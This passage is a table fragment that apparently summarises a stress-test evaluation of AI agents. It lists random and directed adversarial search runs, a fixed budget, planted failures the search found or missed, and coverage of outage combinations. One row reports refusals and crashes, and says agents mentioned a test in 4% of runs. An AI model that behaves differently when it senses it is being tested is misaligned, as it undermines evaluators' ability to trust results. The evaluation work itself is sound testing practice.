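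| Random runs | 30,000 with no failures, so p is below 10^-4 under the stated disturbance model |
| Directed runs | 50 separate searches of 600 runs each; the worst run affected 62 agents, and the best score in nine searches was still improving at the end |
| The stopping rule | A budget of $600,000, fixed in advance |
| Earlier tests | Two earlier batches found failures, and the developers changed the agents after each |
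| Coverage | 95% of pairs of outages and 3% of triples in the random runs |
| Planted failures | The search found 16 of 20; the four it missed all needed outages in three different rounds |
| Refusals, crashes and signs of test awareness | 300 runs ended early; an agent mentioned a test in 4% of the rest, and the report gives results with and without those runs |
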